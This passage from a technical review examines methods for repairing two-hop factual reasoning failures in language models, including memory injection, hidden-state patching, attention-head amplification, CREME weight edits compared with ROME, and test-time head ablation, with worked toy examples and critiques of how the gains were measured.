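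The failures occurred after the first hop. The model had represented the bridge entity by layer 5, and Zhang and colleagues could often replace that representation with one of the same entity from a different fact without losing the answer. When a fact appears alone, the lower layers find its answer and pass it to the upper layers, which only carry it to the output and so are not trained to look up a fact from a bridge entity. Training the upper layers on single facts presented as hidden states substantially improved accuracy on the failing chains, as did running the hidden states through the same layers a second time.

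Large pretrained models may or may not have this fault. If they do, back-patching could repair it too, by returning the bridge entity to layers that can use it. A successful back-patch could then mean that the bridge entity was weak, late, or in the wrong layers.

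## Injecting the name of the bridge entity into an attention layer

In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) tried inserting the name of the missing bridge entity into GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. They called the inserted name a memory and the method memory injection.

Sakarvadia and colleagues began by comparing attention heads, the parallel units whose outputs add up to the output of an attention layer. Applying the logit lens to a single head shows which words its output favours. When GPT2-Small was given the prompt "Russia is mostly located on the continent of", one head in layer 9 favoured words such as "Moscow", "Putin" and "Siberia". When "Russia" was replaced with "the largest country in the world", the same head favoured punctuation marks and words like "the" and "and". They concluded that the model has the relevant knowledge but often fails to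 recall it when the prompt only describes the entity. Not all their examples are this clear. For "The first president of the United States fought in the", the head's top word was "Trump", with the correct name, "Washington", second.

### From a name to a vector

For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", memory injection splits the missing name, "John Lennon", into tokens and turns each token into a one-hot vector. This vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the chosen token's position and 0 everywhere else. The sum of these vectors, $B$, is nonzero only at the positions of the name's tokens.

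$B$ has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2, whereas a hidden state in GPT2-Small has 768. Multiplying $B$ by the transpose of the output matrix $W_U$ turns it into a vector of the right size. The method then multiplies this vector by a chosen strength $\tau$ and adds it to the attention output of one layer $\ell$:

$$a^{\ell} \leftarrow a^{\ell} + \tau\, W_U^{\top} B$$

The model computes its remaining layers as usual. Its weights stay the same, so the injection has no effect on the next prompt.

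A toy model with three words and two-dimensional hidden states shows the arithmetic. Let the rows of its output matrix stand for "John", "Lennon" and "Yoko":

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For "John Lennon", $B = (1, 1, 0)$. Multiplying by the transpose adds the rows for the marked words, which gives $(1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1)$. With a strength of 3, the injected vector is $(6, 3)$, and adding it to an attention output of $(0, 2)$ gives $(6, 5)$.

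When the logit lens is applied to the attention output before the injection, "John" scores 0 and "Lennon" and "Yoko" score 2 each, so "Yoko" has a probability of 47%. After the injection, "John" scores 6, "Lennon" 11 and "Yoko" 5, and the probability of "Yoko" falls to about 0.2%. By itself, the injection mostly makes the model more likely to output "Lennon". For the model to output "Yoko", later layers have to treat the injected vector as the person Lennon and look up his wife.

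The injection directly raised the score of "Yoko" from 2 to 5 because the matrix rows for "Yoko" and "Lennon" overlap. In a real model, the vectors of two names that often occur together may overlap too, and injecting one name can then raise the other's score without any second hop.

The construction is crude in other ways. It ignores word order, so "Lennon John" gives the same vector as "John Lennon". Longer names generally give larger vectors at the same strength. The equation also doesn't specify a token position, although the position matters a lot in the failures described above. Injecting a vector into the attention output is the same as adding it to the residual stream just before the MLP layer, so a successful injection doesn't show that attention was the part that failed.

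### Results on GPT-2

Sakarvadia and colleagues wrote 106 pairs of prompts by hand, and two outside reviewers checked them. One prompt in each pair names the entity ("St. Peter's Basilica is in the city of") and the other describes it ("The biggest church in the world is in the city of"). They generated another 1,000 pairs from templates and a public dataset of linked facts, with prompts like "The country of citizenship of the director of Lilli's Marriage is".

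They injected the bridge entity at every layer of GPT2-Small (12 layers) and GPT2-Large (36 layers), at strengths from 1 to 15. For each combination of layer and strength, they averaged the percentage change in the probability of the expected next token, leaving out cases more than two standard deviations from the mean. As a control, they injected common words instead of the bridge entity at the best layer and strength, using 40 words from each of six lists: adjectives, adverbs, conjunctions, nouns, verbs and common words of any kind. The last column of the table gives the range of the six averages.

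| Model | Prompts | Best layer | Strength | Change with bridge entity | Change with random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | handwritten | 7 | 3 | +45% | −7.6 to −6.0% |
| GPT2-Small | generated | 6 | 5 | +424% | −17.1 to +1.6% |
| GPT2-Large | handwritten | 14 | 10 | +68% | −9.8 to −4.4% |
| GPT2-Large | generated | 8 | 9 | +204% | +3.5 to +17.6% |

The right name did far better than random words in every row, so the gains are not just the effect of disturbing the network.

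The size of the effect varies a lot between prompts. With layer 9 and strength 4 in GPT2-Small, injecting "Bill Gates" into "The founder of Microsoft was born in the city of" raised the probability of "Seattle" from 1.55% to 2.44%. Injecting "Thor" into a prompt about the father of the God of Thunder raised "Odin" from 0.84% to 3.37%, and injecting "Mount Everest" into one about the location of the highest peak raised "Himalayan" from 3.40% to 22.58%. The most convincing case is "The first president to be assassinated succeeded in abolishing", where injecting "Abraham Lincoln" raised "slavery" from 30.46% to 63.09%, making it the model's top prediction.

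### What a gain of 424% amounts to

All the averages are relative gains in probability, not counts of prompts that changed from a wrong answer to a right one. The probability of "Seattle" rose 57%, more than the average for the handwritten prompts, but it reached only 2.44%, so GPT2-Small is still unlikely to output it.

The problem is worst for the generated prompts, which produced the headline gain of 424%. GPT2-Small gave the correct answer an average probability of only 0.07% when the prompt named the bridge entity and 0.086% when the prompt only described it. A 424% increase from 0.086% would raise the probability to just 0.45%. The model did no worse on the two-hop prompts than on the single-hop ones, and for most of them it probably never knew the second fact, so these are not composition failures in the sense used here.

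GPT2-Small had an average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the answer's probability) of 9.64 on the generated two-hop prompts. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.0065%, only around three times what each token would get if the model guessed at random from its vocabulary.

Such low starting values may also explain why random words helped GPT2-Large on these prompts. Anything that lowers the probability of a model's top predictions leaves more for other words, and a very unlikely answer can gain a lot in relative terms. Sakarvadia and colleagues similarly suggest that the generated prompts are harder and leave more room for extra information to help. Neither explanation accounts for why random words mostly made GPT2-Small worse on the same prompts.

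The handwritten prompts are a fairer test. In GPT2-Small, the correct answer had an average probability of 15.7% when the prompt named the entity and 8.7% when it did not. In GPT2-Large, the figures were 28.0% and 15.7%. So there was a real loss to repair, although the researchers didn't check that the model knew both facts behind each prompt.

Writing the entity's name into the prompt raised the average probability by about 80% in both models, whereas the best injections gained 45% and 68%. The comparison is rough, because the injection figures average the gains of individual prompts and leave out outliers, but it gives no reason to think that injecting the name works better than writing it into the prompt.

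The reported gains are also somewhat inflated. For each one, the researchers picked the best of 180 combinations of layer and strength for GPT2-Small, or 540 for GPT2-Large, using the correct answers to the same prompts on which they measured the gain. This is a mild form of oracle selection, which means choosing the layers of an intervention by checking which choice yields the known correct answer. For the random words in the table, they used only the combination that worked best for the names. In a further experiment, they also tried random words at all layers and strengths, and no part of speech did better on average than the names.

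A stricter control would have been to inject the wrong name, such as "Paul McCartney" instead of "John Lennon". A random adjective differs from "John Lennon" in almost every respect, so getting better results with the name does not show that the model used Lennon's identity, since any musician's name may have been enough.

### The method on larger models

Li and colleagues tested memory injection as a baseline for their own method, CREME, which did much better. Their test improves on the original by using larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B, and questions that are genuine composition failures. They injected at different layers, with strengths from 1 to 10.

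At the best setting, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 221% in LLaMA-2-7B and 98% in OpenAlpaca-3B. The LLaMA-2-7B gain is within the range of the GPT-2 results, so the basic effect replicates. The effect carried over less well to other wordings of the same question, where the gains were 30% and 45%.

A more useful measure is how often the correct answer was more probable than the wrong answer the model originally gave. This share rose from 59.5% to 63.0% in LLaMA-2-7B and from 58.0% to 58.7% in OpenAlpaca-3B, so a 221% gain in probability changed the order of the two answers in very few cases. Both shares started above half even though the models had failed these cases, probably in part because Li and colleagues used questions to find the failures and unfinished sentences to test the repairs.

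This happened because the injection also raised the probability of the wrong answer. In the most common type of error, the model answers with the bridge entity itself, such as "France" instead of "Macron", so injecting that entity's name makes the error more likely.

They also measured how the injection affects unrelated questions. Suppose the original question asks for the capital of Lou Pearlman's country, so that the injected name is "United States of America". The test is whether "Washington, D.C." then becomes more likely when the question is about the continent of Emma Bunton's country. On such unrelated questions, the probability of the original answer rose on average to almost 28 times its former value in LLaMA-2-7B and almost 4 times in OpenAlpaca-3B. These increases are again partly due to low starting probabilities, which averaged 0.3% and 0.6% respectively.

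This side effect matters less in practice than it would for a permanent change to the weights, because nobody has to inject "United States of America" into a question about Emma Bunton. It is a bigger problem for the explanation of why the method works. If the name helped by starting the second hop, "Washington, D.C." should become more likely mainly when the question is about a capital. A large rise on unrelated questions suggests that the injection just makes words associated with the name more likely, as the overlap between "Lennon" and "Yoko" did in the toy example. But some of the unrelated questions may also have been about capitals, and in those the injected country could have led to Washington through a genuine second hop.

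Li and colleagues compared two ways of building the vector, and the result may support the simpler explanation. The pseudo-inverse of the output matrix raises the scores of the name's own tokens while disturbing the others as little as possible. The transpose also raises the score of every token with a similar vector, and it always worked better, as would be expected if much of the benefit came from associated words. However, the two versions also differ in size, so the strengths that Li and colleagues tried may just have suited the transpose.

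The best layers for the two models are hard to reconcile. LLaMA-2-7B responded best to an injection at layer 3 of 32, with strength 7, and OpenAlpaca-3B to one at layer 26 of 26, with strength 10, the highest strength tested. An injection at layer 3 leaves the model most of its layers for a second hop, as the hop-by-hop account requires. After an injection at layer 26, only that layer's MLP can process the name before the model predicts its answer, so the injection probably did not help OpenAlpaca-3B by enabling a second hop of the usual kind.

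### Who supplies the name

In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers took the bridge entity from the single-hop prompt in each pair. For a new question, someone would first have to solve half of the problem by identifying the bridge entity.

Sakarvadia and colleagues reply that software could choose the memories automatically, for instance by connecting the model to a knowledge base. Their project page lists automatic selection from knowledge graphs and vector databases among the ideas they would like to pursue with others. This would be feasible, but a system that has looked up "John Lennon" could put the name into the prompt instead of injecting it, which would leave the model with a single-hop question. The system could also get the name by asking the model, which amounts to a short chain of thought. Injection is therefore more valuable as an experiment than as a repair, since it tests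 whether a model that receives the bridge entity can answer the rest of the question.

*TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) presents a system roughly like the one Sakarvadia and colleagues had in mind. It stores facts outside the model as a graph, in which the object of one fact can be the subject of the next. The system uses the model's hidden state as a query to find matching chains of facts, and discards chains that break its rules, for example by using an outdated fact. It then adds a vector built from the best remaining chain to the residual stream. As in memory injection, this vector is made from scaled rows of the output matrix. If no valid chain remains, the system injects nothing.

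On a synthetic graph of about 3,000 facts, the system correctly answered 99.5% of questions with two to four hops, compared with 44.5% for a version that looked up each hop separately without using the graph. This result is weak evidence about composition inside a language model, because the hops are already chained in the graph and the injected vector by default includes the final answer as well as the bridge entity. Whenever the system abstained, the test also used a lookup in the old version of the graph in place of the language model. It is still unknown whether a real model would make good use of the injected vector.

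### Vectors taken from the model's own states

The rows of the output matrix serve to select the next word, and the middle layers may represent a person such as John Lennon quite differently. Sakarvadia and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and planned to replace the matrix with projections learned for each layer.

*Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024), a master's thesis, tests a simpler remedy. It runs the name, such as "The Great Barrier Reef", through the model by itself up to a given layer and injects the resulting hidden state there. Across seven models, the largest being GPT-J, the best injections of this kind raised the probability of the correct answer by 882% on average, compared with 228% for vectors from the input embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the first hidden states, and 182% for vectors from the output matrix. Computing the hidden state takes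 about 1.7 billion arithmetic operations instead of 7,400, but that is still no more than running a few extra tokens through the model. The averages again include the generated prompts, with their problems, so the ranking of the three methods is more informative than the size of the gains.

Later work measured accuracy instead. To get a hidden state for an entity such as Japan, Shi had the model read "This is about Japan" and recorded the state at the last token of the name. To test this state, Shi replaced the entity's name in second-hop prompts with a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a certain person, and overwrote the state at the end of the description with the recorded one. Unlike memory injection, this replaces what the model computed at that position.

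Without the replacement, the models answered 3 to 6% of these prompts correctly. Replacing the state in the early to middle layers, such as layers 2 to 10 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, raised this to 20 to 26%. Naming the entity in the prompt gave 22 to 34%, so replacing the state achieved most of the gain that naming the entity did. Replacing the state in late layers did not help, which fits the view that the second hop needs the bridge entity before the last layers. These accuracies are easier to interpret than a relative gain in probability.

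Shi also ran a version of the wrong-name control, and here the entity's identity clearly mattered. The models had learned new facts through fine-tuning, such as a person's new citizenship, but correctly answered only 21 to 28% of the two-hop questions that depended on them. Inserting the state of the correct entity raised accuracy to between 35 and 55%, depending on the model, whereas inserting the state of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

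Shi compared the two kinds of vector directly, though as training targets rather than injections. Models trained to make the state at the end of the first hop resemble the new entity's output-matrix vector answered 22 to 23% of the dependent questions correctly, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained with the model's own reading of the entity as the target answered 62 to 71% correctly. This is fairly strong evidence that memory injection used the wrong kind of vector.

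Inserted states can also redirect a model's reasoning. Yao and colleagues used prompts such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" and replaced France's representation at the last position with China's. If later layers use the bridge entity, the answer should change to "Renminbi". In LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed as predicted in over 80% of cases.

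All these methods still need someone to name the entity. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, avoid this by strengthening information that the model may already have. They look for attention heads that carry the bridge entity towards the answer and multiply the outputs of those heads by $1 + \alpha$. If $S$ is the set of chosen heads in a layer and $h^{\ell,j}$ the output of head $j$, the change to the attention output is

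$$a^{\ell} \leftarrow a^{\ell} + \alpha \sum_{j \in S} h^{\ell,j}$$

This has the same form as memory injection, except that the added vector comes from the model's own heads.

To find the heads, the researchers estimated how important each one was on three kinds of prompt, which were the first hop alone, the full two-hop question, and the second hop with the bridge entity named. A head scored highly if it mattered for the first two but not the third, because such a head was presumably needed only when the model had to find the entity itself. They did this in five languages and kept the heads that scored highly in all five and that made correct answers less likely when switched off. This left 70 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 3.1 70B and 42 of 5,120 in Qwen 2.5 72B. They also selected smaller or larger sets of heads specific to each language.

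The test used only questions for which the model knew both facts. With $\alpha = 1$, which doubles the output of the shared heads, Llama correctly answered 37 to 52% of the questions that it had got right in English but wrong in Korean, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. Qwen correctly answered 12 to 35%. Doubling the output of randomly chosen heads in the same layers repaired 10% for Llama and 5% for Qwen. These percentages measure corrected answers on models much larger than GPT-2, and the method does not require anyone to supply the bridge entity's name.

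However, the high rates apply to a favourable group of failures, the questions that the model had answered correctly in English. Llama failed 4,639 of the Korean questions and had answered only 519 of these correctly in English. When Kim and colleagues doubled the heads specific to a language, they repaired 5 to 10% of all failures in that language in Llama and 8 to 17% in Qwen. Doubling random heads repaired 2 to 4%.

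It is also uncertain whether the shared heads carry the bridge entity. Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the entity only with the language-specific heads, and even then they read the whole layer's hidden state rather than the head's output. The size of the shared heads' outputs differed by only about 1% between the model's failures and successes. In the failures, those outputs may have contained the right information too weakly for the particular question, or in a slightly wrong direction, but Kim and colleagues leave this open.

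## Editing attention outputs

CREME (Correcting Compositional Reasoning via Model Editing) uses a single failed two-hop question to compute a change to the weights of a few attention layers. The change stays in place for every later prompt, unlike an injected name or a doubled head output. Li and colleagues developed CREME alongside their diagnosis of failures in LLaMA-2-7B.

The errors they had sorted seemed to involve a bridge entity that was weak, late or absent, so they first looked for the part of the network where bringing in information from a run whose prompt names that entity would help most.

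### Finding the layers

The search is a form of activation patching. One run is the failed two-hop question, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and the other is the second-hop question, "The spouse of John Lennon is", which the model answers correctly. Li and colleagues swapped the output of one attention or MLP layer in the first run for its counterpart from the second. The effect of a swap is the change in the probability of the correct answer $o$:

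$$E = p(o \mid a^{\ell} \leftarrow \hat{a}^{\ell}) - p(o)$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ is the output of layer $\ell$ in the two-hop run, and $\hat{a}^{\ell}$ is the output of the same layer in the second-hop run. The swap was tried at the last position and at the end of the first hop, where the output computed at "Lennon" replaces the one computed at "Imagine".

In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest effect came from the attention output at the last position in layers 18 and 19 of 32. These layers lie within the range where erasing the bridge entity had made correct answers less likely, so two different tests point to the same region. The location is approximate because Li and colleagues swapped six neighbouring layers at a time for these results. They also rescaled the effects for each question before averaging, so the averages rank the modules but don't show how much probability each one restores.

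The position at the end of the first hop can still be important, even though swaps there have smaller effects. Such a swap replaces only what a few sublayers add to the hidden state. Shi replaced the whole state at that position in early layers and recovered most of the gain that comes from naming the entity.

Li and colleagues tried the finished edit at layers 5, 10, 19, 23 and 29, and it worked far better at layer 19 than at the others. Their search had also found a large effect at layer 19, though a large effect in a search does not guarantee that a module is the best place to edit.

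### Deriving the edit

Each head in an attention layer collects information from the prompt. The layer joins the heads' results into one vector $k$, and an output matrix $W$ turns $k$ into the attention output, $W^{\top}k$. CREME treats $W$ as a key-value store, in which $k$ is the key and $W^{\top}k$ is its value.

The method takes the key $k$ from the two-hop run and the value $v$ from the second-hop run, both at the last position. It then looks for a new matrix $W'$ with $W'^{\top}k = v$. With this matrix, the layer responds to the question about the performer of "Imagine" as it would if the question named John Lennon.

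Many matrices satisfy this condition, so CREME chooses the one that least disturbs the layer's output on ordinary text. Let the columns of $K$ be keys from Wikipedia passages and $V = W^{\top}K$ the values that the layer currently returns for them. The problem is then to

$$\text{minimise } \lVert W'^{\top}K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'^{\top}k = v$$

The standard tool for a problem of this kind is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $L$ that enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

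$$(W'^{\top}K - V)K^{\top} = L k^{\top}$$

Let $C = KK^{\top}$, which records how strongly ordinary keys use each direction. Since $V = W^{\top}K$, the left side equals $(W'^{\top} - W^{\top})C$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and transposing gives the edit:

$$W' = W + (C^{-1}k)L^{\top}$$

The constraint determines $L$. Inserting the new matrix into $W'^{\top}k = v$ gives $W^{\top}k + L\,(k^{\top}C^{-1}k) = v$, and therefore

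$$L = \frac{v - W^{\top}k}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

The numerator is the layer's target output minus its current output. When we substitute $L$ into the edited matrix, the factor $k^{\top}C^{-1}k$ cancels, which leaves $W'^{\top}k = W^{\top}k + (v - W^{\top}k) = v$, as required.

The same formula shows what happens to any other prompt. If its key is $x$, the edited layer returns

$$W'^{\top}x = W^{\top}x + \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}\,(v - W^{\top}k)$$

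The fraction is 1 when $x$ equals $k$ and 0 when the two keys are orthogonal under the inner product defined by $C^{-1}$. A reworded question usually has a somewhat different key, so it receives only part of the correction.

A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged, and let the ordinary keys be $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Then

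$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the two-hop question produces the key $k = (2, 1)$ and the second-hop question produces the value $v = (2, 5)$. The layer currently returns $(2, 1)$, so the missing part is $(0, 4)$. Next, $C^{-1}k = (0.5, 1)$ and $k^{\top}C^{-1}k = 2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1 = 2$, which gives $L = (0, 2)$. The edited matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

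For the key $(2, 1)$, the layer now returns $(2,\; 1 \times 2 + 3 \times 1) = (2, 5)$, the desired value. A related question with the key $(2, 0.5)$ gets three quarters of the correction, so its output changes from $(2, 0.5)$ to $(2, 3.5)$.

The edit also changes the outputs for the two ordinary keys, from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$ and from $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 3)$, for a total squared change of 8. An edit that used $k$ in place of $C^{-1}k$ would also return the right value for $k$, but with a total squared change of 10.88. Some change to the ordinary outputs is unavoidable in two dimensions, but keys in LLaMA-2-7B have 4,096 dimensions, so an edit has more room to avoid the directions that ordinary text uses most.

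Li and colleagues repeatedly put tens of random tokens in front of each question and averaged the resulting keys and values, so that the edit would also work in other contexts. The match for any one prompt is therefore approximate. They edited six consecutive layers, the same window size as in the search.

The edit changes only how a layer turns the information its attention heads collect into its output, not which positions the heads attend to or what they collect there. In the worst case, the layer has just memorised the output for one question, and the model is no better at combining facts. Testing the model on other questions is therefore more informative than testing it on the one used for the edit.

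### What the edit repaired

Li and colleagues used four scores, all based on the relative change in an answer's probability. Correction measures this change for the correct answer to the edited question, and paraphrase measures it for the same answer when the question is reworded. Generalization uses questions with the same first hop but a different second hop. For example, if the edited question asks for the capital of a person's country, a generalization question might ask for that country's official language. Specificity measures whether the edited question's answer becomes more likely in response to unrelated two-hop questions, so a low score is good.

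| Score | LLaMA-2-7B, before | LLaMA-2-7B, change | OpenAlpaca-3B, before | OpenAlpaca-3B, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 3.2% | +1,700% | 7.2% | +4,330% |
| Paraphrase | 2.3% | +799% | 7.0% | +2,371% |
| Generalization | 13.1% | +127% | 13.5% | +361% |
| Specificity | 0.3% | +86% | 0.6% | +124% |

CREME beat memory injection on every score. But the percentages are again averages of relative gains, which can be dominated by a few questions whose answers the model initially gave a very low probability. This is why the average gain can be 4,330% even though the average starting probability is 7.2%.

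The share of edited questions where the correct answer was more probable than the model's original wrong answer rose from 59.5% to 87.5% in LLaMA-2-7B and from 58.0% to 95.3% in OpenAlpaca-3B. For paraphrases, it rose from 35.7% to 52.9% and from 42.7% to 70.5%, respectively. The edit left the probability of the wrong answer roughly unchanged, whereas memory injection had raised it.

Li and colleagues also report plain accuracy for LLaMA-2-7B, which stayed low after editing. It rose from 6.3% to 18.3% on paraphrases and from 29.9% to 38.3% on questions that share the first hop. The model therefore still got more than four fifths of the paraphrases wrong, even after an edit made for the same question. This may be partly because Li and colleagues edited with unfinished sentences, while many of the paraphrases were full questions, whose keys probably match less well. They don't give the accuracy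 on the edited questions.

The specificity score would detect if a model started answering "Yoko Ono" to unrelated questions, but not if it got worse at them in some other way. Li and colleagues also don't report what happens when a model accumulates hundreds of these edits, which matters more for a lasting change than for an injection.

To apply CREME, someone has to know the bridge entity in order to write the second-hop question. The method doesn't require the final answer, but the model gives it when run on that question. The edit is therefore unnecessary for answering a single question, and its practical value depends on how well the correction carries over to other questions.

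### Comparison with ROME

ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same formula but edits an MLP layer at the last token of a fact's subject. It finds the value by adjusting a vector step by step until the model gives the desired answer. To apply ROME to two-hop questions, Li and colleagues treated the whole description, such as "the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia", as the subject. ROME therefore needs the correct final answer, and it stores that answer under the description without going through the bridge entity.

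The two methods were compared only on OpenAlpaca-3B. The first two rows of the table show how often the correct answer was more probable than the original wrong one.

| Measure | ROME | CREME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer ahead, edited question | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Correct answer ahead, paraphrases | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Generalization | +124% | +361% |
| Specificity (lower is better) | +537% | +124% |

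ROME did slightly better on the edited question, as expected, since it works directly towards the known answer. CREME did better on everything else. The most interesting result is its advantage on questions with a different second hop, since ROME stores only the answer to the original question.

However, the comparison may favor CREME. Li and colleagues ran ROME at layer 5 with settings from an existing implementation, but they chose CREME's layers by running their own search on failures of the same kind. CREME also edits six layers, while ROME edits one.

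ROME's weak generalization fits later results on a different task. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used ROME to write new facts into GPT-2 XL. The model then correctly answered 61.5% of direct questions about those facts, but only 12.5% of the multi-hop questions that depended on them.

### Bridge entity or answer

Li and colleagues hoped that the edited layers would produce the bridge entity, so that later layers could do the second hop. But the value $v$ comes from a run in which the model answers the second-hop question, and by layer 18 or 19 that answer may already be in the attention output. In that case, the edit would supply the answer, "Yoko Ono", directly, and the model would not need to do the second hop.

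Research on single-hop questions makes this a serious possibility. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) projected the attention output at the last position onto the vocabulary for 1,209 questions that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL answered correctly. For 68.2% of the questions, the answer was the top token in at least one layer, usually an upper one. In these cases, the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention had selected it from many other associations.

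CREME's layers in LLaMA-2-7B, 18 and 19, are slightly past the middle of the network, at about the same relative depth as layers 27 to 29 of GPT-2 XL. Geva and colleagues found many of the heads that map a subject to its attribute between layers 24 and 45 of GPT-2 XL, so CREME's layers correspond to a depth near the lower end of that range.

In Zhang and colleagues' 8-layer transformer, the lower layers answer single-hop questions by themselves. A linear map could nearly predict the final hidden state from the state after layer 5 for these questions, but it worked much less well for two-hop questions. A second-hop question is a single-hop question, so a vector taken from the middle layers while the model processes it may well contain the answer.

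Editing a model with one question sometimes also corrects its answer to a question with a different second hop, as one of Li and colleagues' cases shows. C. Auguste Dupin is a fictional French detective created by the American writer Edgar Allan Poe. When they asked LLaMA-2-7B for the country of Dupin's creator, it answered "France". After they edited the model with this question, it also changed its answer about the city where Dupin's creator died, from "Paris" to the correct "Baltimore, Maryland". If $v$ contained only the answer "United States", it could make American cities more likely, but it would hardly single out Baltimore, so $v$ seems to contain something about Poe as well.

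Other cases are weaker evidence. After an edit using the question about the capital of the DJ Sven Väth's country, the model's answer for that country's official language changed from "Germany" to "German". The model could have made a second hop from Germany, but a vector for "Berlin" could also favour "German" by association. In another example, the edited answer is "Washington, D.C." and the answer to the related question is "American English". The average generalization score doesn't distinguish these cases from the stronger ones.

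A third possibility is that $v$ contains several facts about the bridge entity at once. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls single facts and found heads that extract the same attributes of a subject whatever the question asks. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head still strongly favoured "basketball". Other heads respond to the relation and favour many countries or many cities, whoever the subject is. The correct answer scores highest because the heads' contributions add up. If LLaMA-2-7B works the same way, the attention output for Poe's nationality could already favour "Baltimore" a little, and a later question about a city could make it the top answer without a genuine second hop.

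*InversionView* (2024) reports a similar pattern, in which heads that attend to a subject usually move its main attribute, though different heads sometimes move different attributes. It suggests that a whole attention layer's output may look like the requested answer because several such contributions add up. The pattern slightly weakens the third explanation for the Dupin case, since the city where Poe died is unlikely to be his main attribute.

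CREME's new values most likely hold a mixture of the bridge entity and the final answer, because they replace the summed output of all heads in six neighbouring layers. Zhao and colleagues examined individual heads in 100 two-hop cases in GPT-2 Large and measured how much each one helped to restore the bridge entity and how much it helped to restore the final answer. Heads that mainly restored the bridge entity tended to come earlier than those that mainly restored the answer, but many did both.

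The modest generalization gain does not show whether $v$ carries the bridge entity or an answer. A question about the city where Dupin's creator died has a different key from one about the creator's country, so it receives only part of the correction, and the gain would be small even if $v$ contained only Poe. A better test would take $v$ from another question about the same bridge entity, for example by repairing the question about the creator's country with the value from "Edgar Allan Poe died in the city of". If the model then answered "United States", $v$ would have supplied Poe, and if it answered "Baltimore", $v$ would have supplied the answer to the other question.

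### Switching off single heads

Researchers can also change attention outputs temporarily, one head at a time. Kim and colleagues doubled the output of helpful heads, while test-time correction (TCR) switches off heads that push the model towards a wrong answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a team that includes most of CREME's developers, introduced TCR in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*.

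The tasks in this study require long written chains of reasoning, unlike two-hop fact questions, and each step counts as a "hop". In one task, a coin starts heads up, 50 people in turn either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must output which side is up at the end. In the others, it multiplies long numbers, adds and subtracts a series of numbers, joins the last letters of words, counts fruit, or traces one of two short programs. All the information is in the prompt and each step is easy, but accuracy falls sharply as the number of steps grows.

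Li and colleagues found that most failures came from a few types of error. In the coin task with 50 people, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were wrong names, such as "Alexander" when it was Matthew's turn. This let them study the single token where a solution first went wrong.

To find the responsible heads, they set the output of one head to zero at every position and ran the model again. For a token $t$ after the text $x$, the effect of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

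$$g(t) = p(t \mid x) - p(t \mid x,\; h^{\ell,j} = 0)$$

A head supports the error if $g$ is clearly positive for the wrong token. Li and colleagues averaged this effect over ten wrong predictions and, separately, over ten correct ones. A few heads in the lowest layers were necessary for any sensible prediction. Apart from these, the heads that supported wrong predictions were almost entirely different from those that supported correct ones.

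In the coin task, switching off any one of four specific attention heads raised the average probability of the correct name by about 0.6. On new samples from the coin and multiplication tasks, switching off a single head corrected many errors and generally left correct predictions intact.

The model usually still represented the correct name. Li and colleagues applied the logit lens to two heads in the upper layers that write the answer, and on average the wrong name ranked about 2nd or 3rd and the correct one about 4th. This resembles the competition between "Maria" and "Leopold" in two-hop questions about Mozart's mother. The heads whose removal helped were often much lower in the network. For Qwen2.5-7B, the eight that TCR uses are all in the first four of 28 layers. These heads probably act indirectly, by changing what later layers receive.

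To use this during generation, TCR has to decide when to intervene and which head to remove. For the first decision, it computes the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_{t} p(t \mid x) \log p(t \mid x)$$

If $H$ exceeds 0.3, a small classifier reads the text so far and ranks eight to ten candidate heads. TCR switches off each of the top three in a separate run and chooses the next token by majority vote. The classifier is a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on errors from five of the seven tasks and kept the other two, fruit counting and one of the programs, for testing.

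The table gives the average accuracy across all seven tasks. DoLa, an earlier method for reducing false statements, compares the last layer's predictions with those of earlier layers. TCR-gold is a version of TCR that is given the exact locations of the errors.

| Model | Unchanged | DoLa | TCR | TCR-gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 42.6% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
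| LLaMA 3 8B | 37.5% | 37.1% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 75.8% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

TCR improved on the unchanged model by between 1.6 and 6.8 percentage points. This is a better measure of its effect than its lead of about 6 to 13 points over DoLa, a weak baseline that made three of the four models worse. Li and colleagues ran DoLa with a penalty on repeated words, which may have lowered its scores on tasks where the model has to write almost the same line dozens of times.

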